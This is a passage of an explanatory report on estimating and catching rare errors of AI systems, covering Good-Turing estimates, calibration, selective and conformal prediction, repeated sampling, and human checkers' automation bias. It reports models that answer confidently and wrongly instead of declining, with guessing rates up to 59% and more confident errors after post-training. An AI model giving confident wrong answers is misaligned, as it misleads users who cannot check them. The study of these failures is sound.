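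The definition of a failure may also change after the test. Liu and colleagues estimated how often TinyStories-33M wrote a toxic story, then lowered the threshold for "toxic" and reused the same samples. The true probability rose from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Estimates from the two methods that draw from a modified distribution had been within 8% of the truth before the change but were now about 60% too low, because those methods had concentrated on stories that met the old definition. Three of the four weighted-ensemble variants stayed within about 2%.

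Another obstacle is that importance sampling and the straight-line method need the model's probabilities for each token, and Angell and colleagues' version needs its weights. A hospital that buys a commercial model usually has neither, so it depends on the developer to run the analysis. The experiments also used models far smaller than the current leading ones. Angell and colleagues left to future work both conversations of several turns and models that reason before answering.

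Finally, the rare failures that happen in real use may have a different cause from the one researchers measured. Suppose that a model, given the right patient's record, recommends a tenfold overdose once in ten million prescriptions. If a software fault attaches the wrong record once in 100,000 prescriptions, and one in ten of those mix-ups leads to an overdose, the fault causes ten times as many overdoses as the model's randomness does with the right record. Sampling more answers from the model with the right record would not reveal the fault. Many image classifiers always give the same output for the same picture, so all their rare failures come from rare inputs.

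### Failure modes nobody has seen

Nobody can write a recognition program for a failure mode that nobody has thought of. It is still possible to estimate how often such failures will occur. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If testers have run n random cases and f₁ failure modes have appeared exactly once, then

chance that the next case shows a new failure mode ≈ f₁ / n

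To see why, let pⱼ be the probability that a case shows failure mode j. The probability that the mode is absent from n tests and appears in the next case is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ. The probability that it appears exactly once in n tests is npⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing the second expression by n gives pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost equal to the first, and the sums over all modes are almost equal too. The number of modes seen exactly once, divided by n, therefore estimates the probability that the next case shows a mode that testers have not seen.

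Suppose that 1,000 tests produce 11 errors, with nine failure modes seen once and one seen twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next case fails in a new way is 9/1,000, or 0.9%. The observed error rate is 1.1%, so about four-fifths of future errors would be of kinds the testers have not seen. If engineers fixed all ten known modes perfectly, they should expect the error rate to fall only to about 0.9%, which is about 9,000 errors a year in a system that handles a million cases.

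The estimate is uncertain because it depends on only nine events. Its standard error is roughly √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where f₂ is the number of modes seen twice, and the 95% interval is about 0.3% to 1.5%. An estimate of zero would not prove that testers had found every failure mode, because a mode that affects 0.3% of cases has a 5% chance of not appearing in 1,000 tests.

The method assumes that each test case is an independent draw from the cases the system will meet, that conditions stay the same, and that the testers notice every error. They must also sort errors into modes consistently. If they treated all 11 errors as different, the estimate would be 1.1%, and if they put all 11 under "wrong answer", it would be zero. The estimate gives the frequency of new modes but not their severity, which could range from a misplaced comma to a fatal dose.

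Software engineers use the same idea in fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it crash. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing as a search for species, where a species might be a path through the program's code. The number of paths seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs, estimates the chance that the next input will take a new path. If every new bug lies on a new path, that chance is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal a new bug.

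Modern fuzzers break one of the method's assumptions because they build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk for these fuzzers. An engineer who trusts the estimates may stop when the program needs orders of magnitude more testing. People who probe an AI system by building on their successful attacks break the same assumption, so they can't apply the formula to their results without a correction.

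## Telling which outputs are wrong

Even an exact failure rate does not show which outputs are wrong. The usual signal for that is a confidence score for each output. Such a score can be good in calibration or in discrimination, and a system can have either without the other.

### 99% confidence in every output

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of correct outputs. Discrimination is how well the confidence score ranks correct outputs above wrong ones. Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

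Suppose the hypothetical system gives each of its million outputs a confidence of 99%, and 990,000 of them are right. Its calibration is perfect, but every output has the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 and the score can't be used to locate the 10,000 errors. Now suppose it gives 51% to every correct output and 50% to every wrong one. It is then badly calibrated, because 99% of its outputs are right while its scores are all near 50%. But its AUROC is 1, and a user could find all 10,000 errors by selecting the outputs with the lower score.

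The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 to get a predictability score for AI agents. The version with 99% confidence in everything would score 0.99, because its confidence is far off only for the 1% of outputs that are wrong. When errors are rare, a system can therefore get an almost perfect predictability score without locating any of them.

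Rabanser and colleagues also measured calibration and discrimination separately, for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test involving web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning, and on the 26 sound airline tasks of τ-bench. They attempted each task five times and rated their own confidence after finishing. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it did not clearly improve and was worse in some of the newest models. The gain on τ-bench is less certain, because an agent that fails only a few of 26 tasks leaves few failures to rank.

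### Answering only when confident

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence score exceeds a threshold and refers the other cases to someone else. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers the error rate among the remaining answers if the confidence score separates correct answers from wrong ones well.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of the hypothetical system's errors and wrongly flags 5% of its correct outputs. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 errors and 49,500 of the 990,000 correct outputs, so 58,500 cases go to review. The system answers the other 941,500 itself, and 1,000 of those answers, or 0.11%, are wrong. Reviewing fewer than 6% of cases therefore reduces the error rate among the unreviewed answers to about a ninth of the original rate.

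If the detector catches a share d of the errors, it misses 10,000 × (1 − d) a year. To leave about one error a year, it has to catch 99.99%. The operator can catch more errors by also flagging less suspicious outputs, but this flags more correct outputs too. The table shows how many correct outputs get flagged if the suspicion scores of correct and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width.

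| Errors caught | Errors left | Correct outputs flagged | Cases to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 5% | 58,500 |
| 99% | 100 | 27% | about 281,000 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 57% | about 569,000 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 79% | about 788,000 |

Under this assumption the detector has an AUROC of about 0.98, which is very good, but reviewers would still have to check almost four-fifths of all cases to leave only one error. Real scores may follow other curves, but the last few errors usually take a lot of extra review to catch because they look most like correct outputs.

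The operator also needs evidence that the detector works this well. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that it catches 99.99% of errors requires testing it on about 30,000 known errors and having it catch every one. If one output in 100 is wrong, testers would have to grade about 3 million outputs to find that many errors.

### Detecting errors and knowing the answer

If a detector flagged every wrong answer to a set of yes/no questions and no correct answers, the operator could get every question right by reversing the flagged answers. So if nobody can build a system that is always right about these questions, nobody can build such a detector either.

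The same reasoning applies to imperfect detectors. In the example above, only 15% of the flagged outputs are wrong, so reversing all of them would correct 9,000 errors and create 49,500 new ones. Reversing flagged outputs raises accuracy only if more than half of them are wrong, and a developer with a detector that good could use it to improve the system's accuracy immediately. Once a system makes the best possible use of its information, no detector with the same information can pick out a group of yes/no answers that are mostly wrong, though it can still pick out answers that are more doubtful than the rest. To find a group that is mostly wrong, a detector needs information that the system did not have, such as a blood test or a second scan.

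When a question has many possible answers, the limit is weaker. A pharmacist who knows that a dose of 50 mg is wrong does not yet know the right dose. The limit is weaker still when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check 83 × 97 with one multiplication. A computer can check an exam timetable for clashes far faster than it can find a timetable without any. In such tasks, a perfect detector may be easy to build even though the system that proposes the answers is often wrong.

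This helps only as far as the check covers what matters. A timetable without clashes may still leave out an exam. Many critical uses have no easy check. To find out whether a program has read a scan correctly, somebody has to read the scan again, order another test or wait to see whether the patient falls ill.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues devised conformal prediction, which can use almost any model's scores to produce a set of answers instead of a single one. The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with a probability that the user chooses in advance.

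Suppose the user chooses 99% and has 999 labelled cases. For each case, the user records the probability that the model gave to the right answer, then finds the tenth lowest of these values. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose probability is at least that high. If the new case comes from the same source as the labelled cases, the probability of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The set misses the right answer only if that probability is among the lowest ten, which happens 1% of the time.

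The proof doesn't assume that the model is accurate or well calibrated, but the 99% is an average over all cases. The night photographs from the first section make up 5% of cases. If the sets contain the right answer for 99.8% of daytime pictures and only 84% of night pictures, the average is still 99%. The guarantee therefore holds overall, but it doesn't cover someone who encounters the system only at night.

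On yes/no questions, the miss rate among definite answers can also be much higher than the average. A set that contains both "yes" and "no" cannot be wrong, but it doesn't answer the question. If 80% of the sets contain both, all the misses are in the other 20%, so a 1% miss rate over all cases means that 5% of the definite answers are wrong.

Conformal prediction also needs samples as large as those in the earlier sections. For a guarantee of 99.9999%, the user needs at least 999,999 labelled cases. With fewer, the method can meet the guarantee only by giving a set that contains every possible answer. After a distribution shift, a new case is no longer equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking, so the guarantee no longer applies.

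### Training models to hold back

A developer can also train a model to produce more useful confidence scores. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of doing so with Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters. The first rewards correct answers and ignores confidence. The second adds a penalty based on the Brier score. The third, the paper's own method, ranks a batch of answers by stated confidence and gives higher-ranked answers a larger reward if they are correct and a larger penalty if they are wrong.

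The table gives their results on questions that require several reasoning steps. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The two confidence columns cover only questions that all three models got right or all three got wrong.

| Training reward | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration error | Accuracy of the most confident 10% |
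|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 100% | 98% | 0.56 | 45.5% |
| Correctness and calibration | 45% | 39% | 0.05 | 53.5% |
| Ranking | 89% | 52% | 0.24 | 66.0% |

The second model was by far the best calibrated, but the third was better at choosing which questions to answer. Luo and colleagues conclude that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for selective prediction. They also rescaled the first model's confidence after training, a standard fix for poor calibration, but this didn't help because rescaling doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence.

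Their medical test shows that meeting even a modest accuracy target can mean leaving most questions unanswered. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, all the trained models were 57% to 59% accurate when they answered everything. Luo and colleagues used 1,272 questions to choose thresholds that should give 75% accuracy, then tested them on another 1,273. The model trained on ranking answered 3.0% of the questions and got 78.9% of those right (30 out of 38). The model trained on calibration answered 1.4% and got 72.2% right (13 out of 18). Luo and colleagues say the first model met the target and the second missed it, but the 95% interval for 30 out of 38 runs from about 63% to 90%, so these samples are too small to show whether either model met the target. Even the ranking model left 97% of the questions unanswered, and about one in five of its answers was wrong. A stronger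 model would do better, as Luo and colleagues point out.

### Guessing rates from 4% to 59%

Current leading models know far more than Qwen2.5-7B, but they differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions from business, law, health and other fields and lets them decline to answer. It calls the following number the "hallucination rate":

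wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

Models differ in how often they give a wrong answer to questions they could not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' live results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. The rate also depends on the effort setting. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, gives 11% for Carbon at high effort.

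Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly and give no partial answers. The first answers 59% of the remaining questions incorrectly and declines the others, so it gives 17.7 wrong answers per 100 questions, and about 20% of its answers are wrong. The second answers only 4% of the remaining questions incorrectly and declines the others, so it gives 1.2 wrong answers per 100 questions, and about 1.7% of its answers are wrong. The two models have the same accuracy, but the second has declined almost every question it would have got wrong.

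A low rate is not enough by itself, because a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Artificial Analysis therefore publishes a net score as well, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. It ranks first because it answered more questions correctly, but about 13% of the answers it gave were wrong. The test leaves out questions that have become too easy for the leading models, so error rates in everyday use should be lower.

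Guessing rates can fall without a loss of knowledge. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. But at 51%, the model still gives a wrong answer to about half of the questions it cannot answer correctly, and the user needs another way to recognise those answers.

### Visible signs, self-checks and repeated samples

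In one test, the features a user can see barely helped to tell wrong answers from right ones. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, studied the language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple lets app developers use on its devices. They collected 3,019 short answers for which the model had stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100, and 2,161 were wrong. They trained a classifier to separate right from wrong using 15 visible features, such as length, readability, hedging words and the stated confidence. It reached an AUROC of 0.55, where chance is 0.5, and a more flexible classifier reached 0.57. On a wider set of factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% and had an AUROC of 0.47.

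The 15 features don't include what the answers mean, so a user who knows the subject may still notice that one is absurd. People who ask because they don't know the answer can't rely on this.

Repeated sampling worked better. Pandey and colleagues drew five answers to each question and measured how much the answers agreed. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia questions and 0.79 on school mathematics problems. The best signal from a single answer was its length, which reached 0.68 on the mathematics problems but only 0.51 on trivia.

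These values are useful but far below the 0.98 of the detector above. If the scores again followed two bell curves, a detector with an AUROC of 0.79 that flagged 5% of correct outputs would catch only about 31% of the errors. About 6,900 of the hypothetical system's errors would still go unflagged each year. To catch 90% of the errors, the detector would have to flag more than half of all correct outputs.

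Pandey and colleagues' own filter shows the same trade-off. They tested it on 103 factual questions, of which the model had answered 44 correctly and 59 wrongly. With the filter, the model answered only when the five samples agreed well enough, and it got 24 of 29 answers right. The filter removed 54 of the 59 errors, but also 20 of the 44 correct answers. Accuracy rose from 43% to 83% at a coverage of 28%. The error rate among the remaining answers is 5 in 29, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 36%.

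Another method is to ask the model whether its own answer is right. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this with five small models on multiple-choice questions. The confidence score was the probability the model gave to "True" rather than "False" when asked to judge its answer. Phalod compared this with a score based on the probability the model had given to the words of its answer, which needs no second question.

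| Model | Questions | AUROC, answer's probability | AUROC, self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | Science (ARC-Challenge) | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Qwen-7B | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.56 | 0.36 |

The first result is better than any that Pandey and colleagues obtained from five samples, though on different questions and with a different model. The last is worse than chance, meaning that TinyLlama usually gave higher confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones. For Qwen-1.5B, a smaller relative of the first model, rewording the self-check changed the AUROC on the misconception questions from 0.55 to 0.62. An operator therefore has to test a self-check on labelled cases of the relevant kind before relying on it. A model that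 has learned a misconception is likely to repeat it when asked to check its answer.

### Agreement and a floor on the error rate

A common refinement of repeated sampling compares the meaning of the answers instead of their wording. A program groups the sampled answers by meaning and calculates the semantic entropy

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of samples with meaning j. If ten samples all mean the same, H is 0, and if they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69. The higher the entropy, the less the model should be trusted on that question.

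*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On trivia questions, it had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.88. But many answers from one model, a version of Qwen3, had zero entropy, and these included both right and wrong answers. No entropy threshold can separate them. Even if the system gives only its zero-entropy answers, some will be wrong, and a stricter threshold cannot lower the error rate any further.

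Even when a system can decline questions, the error rate on those it answers can remain high. Using entropy-based scores on biomedical questions, Phillips and colleagues could not get Ministral 8B's error rate below 15% unless the system declined nearly everything. When they set a stricter target using one set of questions, the error rate on new questions stayed well above that target.

Phillips and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer will be correct. The probe gave different scores to answers that all had zero entropy, and its scores often marked the wrong ones as more likely to be wrong. On trivia questions, it did better than semantic entropy for Qwen but worse for Llama and Ministral. Combining the two usually gave better results than entropy alone, and it lowered the floor for Ministral. However, the probe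 needs labelled answers for training, and the strictest target in these tests was an error rate of 5%.

### Errors that repeat

Repeated sampling can catch an error only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. If it gives the same wrong answer with probability q each time, all k samples agree on that answer, and the error passes the check, with probability qᵏ.

| Probability of the same wrong answer (q) | Passes 5 samples | Passes 10 samples | Passes 100 samples |
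|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Drawing more samples catches more of the errors in the middle rows, but it also rejects more correct answers. If the model gives a correct answer 90% of the time, at least one of ten samples will differ from that answer in about 65% of cases. No number of samples will catch the errors in the last row.

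Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to produce more confident errors. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training. They counted an answer as confident if the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 95%. Each model gave between 38 and 104 confident wrong answers before post-training, and 10 to 35 times as many afterwards. The largest increase was in Qwen3-8B, from 50 to 1,768.

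Post-training also made the models confident about more of their correct answers, so the multiples overstate the harm to a user who relies on a threshold. In Qwen3-8B, the number of confident correct answers rose from 1,885 to 5,140. The error rate among all confident answers rose about tenfold, from 2.6% to 25.6%, which is still a serious loss for that user.

Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers to each question behind these confident errors, and 68.4% of the errors came back as the identical false answer. They report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 before post-training and 0.51 after it, which makes it almost useless. Phillips and colleagues got better results on trivia questions, where semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88 for three of their four models, and at least those three had also gone through post-training. The makeup of the questions may explain part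 of the difference, since more than half of Huang and colleagues' questions come from PopQA, which includes many obscure people and things.

The catch rates in the two studies of filtering are not directly comparable. Pandey and colleagues' filter removed 92% of errors, but it also removed 45% of correct answers. Huang and colleagues required every method to keep at least 97% of correct answers and counted only confident errors, which are the hardest to catch. In their test, agreement among ten samples removed only 22 of 324 confident errors, or 6.8%. A detector's catch rate therefore means little without the share of correct outputs it flags and the kind of errors in the test.

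Under the same 97% requirement, none of the methods that Huang and colleagues tried on a finished model removed more than 8.3% of its confident errors. They had more success changing post-training to limit how strongly the model can come to favour one answer over another. This change led to 35% fewer confident errors than the standard method after eight passes through the training data, but only 2.4% fewer after one pass.

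Stronger models make repeatable errors too, as GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did on the reworded financial questions described earlier. Repeated sampling also cannot reveal an error introduced before the model runs, such as the wrong patient's record in the previous section.

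## What human checkers catch and what checking costs

An operator who cannot tell which outputs are wrong has to either check every output or accept that some errors will get through. Checking a random sample still lets errors through. If reviewers check 100,000 of the hypothetical system's million outputs, they will find about 1,000 of its 10,000 errors. They can then estimate the error rate well, but the other 9,000 errors remain among the 900,000 unchecked outputs. An operator who doesn't check a sample also doesn't know how many errors are getting through.

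### The break-even condition

Suppose that a person needs H minutes to do a case unaided. With the system, someone spends P minutes preparing the input and getting the output, and V minutes checking it. A share q of outputs are wrong, and each of these takes another R minutes to put right. If the checker finds every error, the system saves work only if

P + V + qR < H

Suppose a case in the running example takes 10 minutes unaided. With the system, each case takes 1 minute to prepare and 4 minutes to check, and the 1% that are redone take another 10 minutes. The average is then 1 + 4 + 0.01 × 10 = 5.1 minutes, which saves about 82,000 hours a year over a million cases. If checking takes 9 minutes, the average rises to 10.1 minutes and the operator would do better without the system.

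Even a system that was never wrong would save only another six seconds per case if people kept checking it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies the same limit to GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. OpenAI announced that leading models could do these tasks "roughly 100x faster" than experts. Once an expert reviews every output and redoes the failures, the speedup for GPT-5 is 1.12 to 1.39 times. Lijo calculates that review time alone would cap the speedup at 3.6 times, however good the model was.

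Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the cases for one and 29.6% for the other, a difference of 96,000 reviews per million cases.

Measured time savings from AI are often smaller than people expect. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In the live pilots it covers, clinicians edited nearly every draft they used, and time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. A Dartmouth-led team analysed more than 146,000 conversations and concluded that such drafts could add editing work, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal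 Replies* (2026). In a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025 but believed they had been 20% faster, as reported in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

The break-even condition leaves out the errors that checkers miss. Suppose that people working unaided get 0.3% of cases wrong, and that checkers catch half of the system's errors, leaving 0.5% of cases wrong. The system then saves 4.95 minutes per case and adds 0.002 errors per case. Lijo divides the time saved by the added errors to get a "break-even defect cost", which here is 2,475 minutes, or about 41 hours. The system is worth using if an extra error is a smaller loss than 41 hours of work, as it is for a misfiled holiday photograph but not for a death or a wrecked plant.

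### Fewer errors, weaker checks

Lijo also works out how long a sensible checker should look. In this model, the chance of overlooking an error falls exponentially with checking time, and κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. If a missed error costs c minutes, the checker should go on until the share of outputs with an undetected error has fallen to

κ / (c − R)

The table applies this to the running example, with κ set at one minute and the loss from a missed error at about 100,000 minutes, or roughly a year of full-time work.

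| System's error rate | Checking time per output | Errors caught | Errors left per million outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9 minutes | 99.9% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 4.6 minutes | 99% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 2.3 minutes | 90% | 10 |
| 0.001% | none | none | 10 |

A thousandfold improvement in the system saves seven minutes of checking per output, but the same number of errors get through. The checkers in the table look less because there is less to find, not because they are careless. This number stays exactly the same only under the exponential assumption, and Lijo found that the number of remaining errors drifts under other patterns of detection.

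The checker also has to know the true error rate to decide how long to check, but often nobody has measured it. A checker who believes the rate is 0.1% when it is 1% will check each output for 4.6 minutes and leave 100 errors per million instead of 10. This saves 2.3 minutes of checking per output but adds about 9 minutes of later damage. An inflated accuracy figure can therefore cause harm even if people check every output. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked figures in business briefs. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when they gave the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. For human reviewers, this is still a prediction.

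People also miss targets more often when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which university students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous "blasts" and other cells. The students knew in advance what share were blasts. When the share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the blasts on average, and they missed a smaller proportion when blasts were more common. Taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate slightly, because a vote amplifies whichever answer most people give. The students were undergraduates with a little practice, not pathologists, but researchers have seen the same effect in radiology and airport baggage screening. A person checking a system that is 99% accurate is looking for errors in 1% of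 its outputs, a tenth of the share that blasts made up in that experiment.

A more accurate system can then leave more errors after checking. Suppose an old version is wrong 2% of the time and checkers catch 80% of its errors, so 4,000 errors per million outputs get through. A new version is wrong 1% of the time, but checkers catch only half of its errors, so 5,000 get through. If the catch rate had fallen only to 70%, 3,000 would get through. The operator has to measure the catch rate again after each improvement to find out whether fewer errors now get through.

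Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images for prizes. Blasts made up 20% of the unlabelled images. These were mixed with images that had known answers, on which labellers got feedback. When blasts made up half of the known images instead of 20%, labellers missed fewer blasts among the unlabelled ones. An operator could similarly plant known errors among the outputs, which would also measure the share of them that checkers catch.

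### Automation bias

A checker who sees the system's answer may accept it and disregard contrary information, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

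| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify, so this bias is likely to be worst where a second opinion would be most useful. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality says that AI tools are often meant to reduce clinicians' mental workload, and that clinicians may review outputs less carefully to get that benefit.

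In an experiment published in June 2025, Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University tested people with AI predictions that ranged from very good to very bad (Ohio State University, *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings*, 2025). The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each assessed ten historical intensive-care cases from a display of vital signs, laboratory results and other patient data. Depending on the condition, they had no AI help, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both. They rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

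Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. In their article for AI Frontiers, the researchers give 53% to 67% for the most accurate predictions, and report that performance was 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A drop of more than 100% means participants became more worried about the stable patients than about those in danger. For example, suppose nurses without AI rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients. A 120% drop would turn that 3-point gap into −0.6.

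Adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Rayo said that the prediction, a solid red bar on the screen, "swept everything else away". Nurses working alone easily handled some cases that the algorithm struggled with, but participants got those cases wrong when the screen showed a misleading prediction. Follow-up analyses suggest that participants could not reliably recognise a wrong prediction, in which case telling them to be more careful would not be enough. The researchers do not attribute the mistakes to laziness.

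Most participants were students, and the largest effects come from the extreme cases. If every prediction were either as good or as bad as those extremes, the average effect would be positive as long as fewer than about a third of predictions were misleading. A hospital could gain from such a tool overall, but it could not count on nurses to catch the tool's errors, because when the tool was wrong, nurses using it did worse than nurses working alone.

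### Doctors reviewing faulty drafts

In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. One draft attributed a child's diabetic emergency to a stomach bug. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and that 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one physician corrected all four. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, yet 90% considered the drafts trustworthy. Biro and colleagues suggest that a run of mostly correct drafts made the physicians less vigilant. The experiment had no group writing replies unaided, so it doesn't show how many of these mistakes the physicians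 would have made themselves.

If checkers of the hypothetical system also missed two-thirds of errors, checking all million outputs would leave about 6,700 of the 10,000 errors. Checking only the 58,500 outputs flagged by the detector in the previous section would leave about 7,000, because the detector finds 90% of the errors. The full check would therefore cover 941,500 more outputs to catch about 300 more errors. Checkers might also do better on the flagged outputs, because 15% of them are wrong, compared with 1% of all outputs.

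Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors chose the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If they did as well as the other group on the three sound cases, they were right in about 62% of the faulty ones. Seeing errors in half of the recommendations may have made them suspicious sooner than seeing an error in one of every 100 would.

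### Where checking works

Checking can still help. It works better when it takes little effort, when errors are easy to see, and perhaps when the reviewer forms a judgement before seeing the machine's answer.

Some checks need little or no human effort. For example, a program can verify a formal mathematical proof. In software, AI reviewers now find many of the bugs that people overlook. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested review agents on known bugs from real projects. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had found only after the code was merged. Nobody knows its catch rate for bugs that no one has found yet. People also still spend time reviewing AI-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on it than on code written by people.

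Even an easy check catches errors only if someone does it. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up whether a cited case exists, yet *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown each year despite sanctions. The paper also tested AI checkers on excerpts with planted errors. A GPT-5 agent caught 84.4% of the errors, and its scores imply that about 41% of its flags were right. A lawyer would therefore have to look up two or three flagged citations for each real error, which is a small job. However, all the models struggled with the subtler kinds of error.

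Some errors are easy to see. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes from speech recognition software by 88%, from 63.6% to 7.8%, whereas the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation corrected about a third. Errors were much more common in the speech recognition notes, and a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, while the reply about a stomach bug reads well. Omissions are harder to catch because there is nothing on the page to notice, and AI checkers have particular trouble with them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave AI graders pairs of clinical notes, one of them flawed. The graders scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it had an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing (chance is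 50%).

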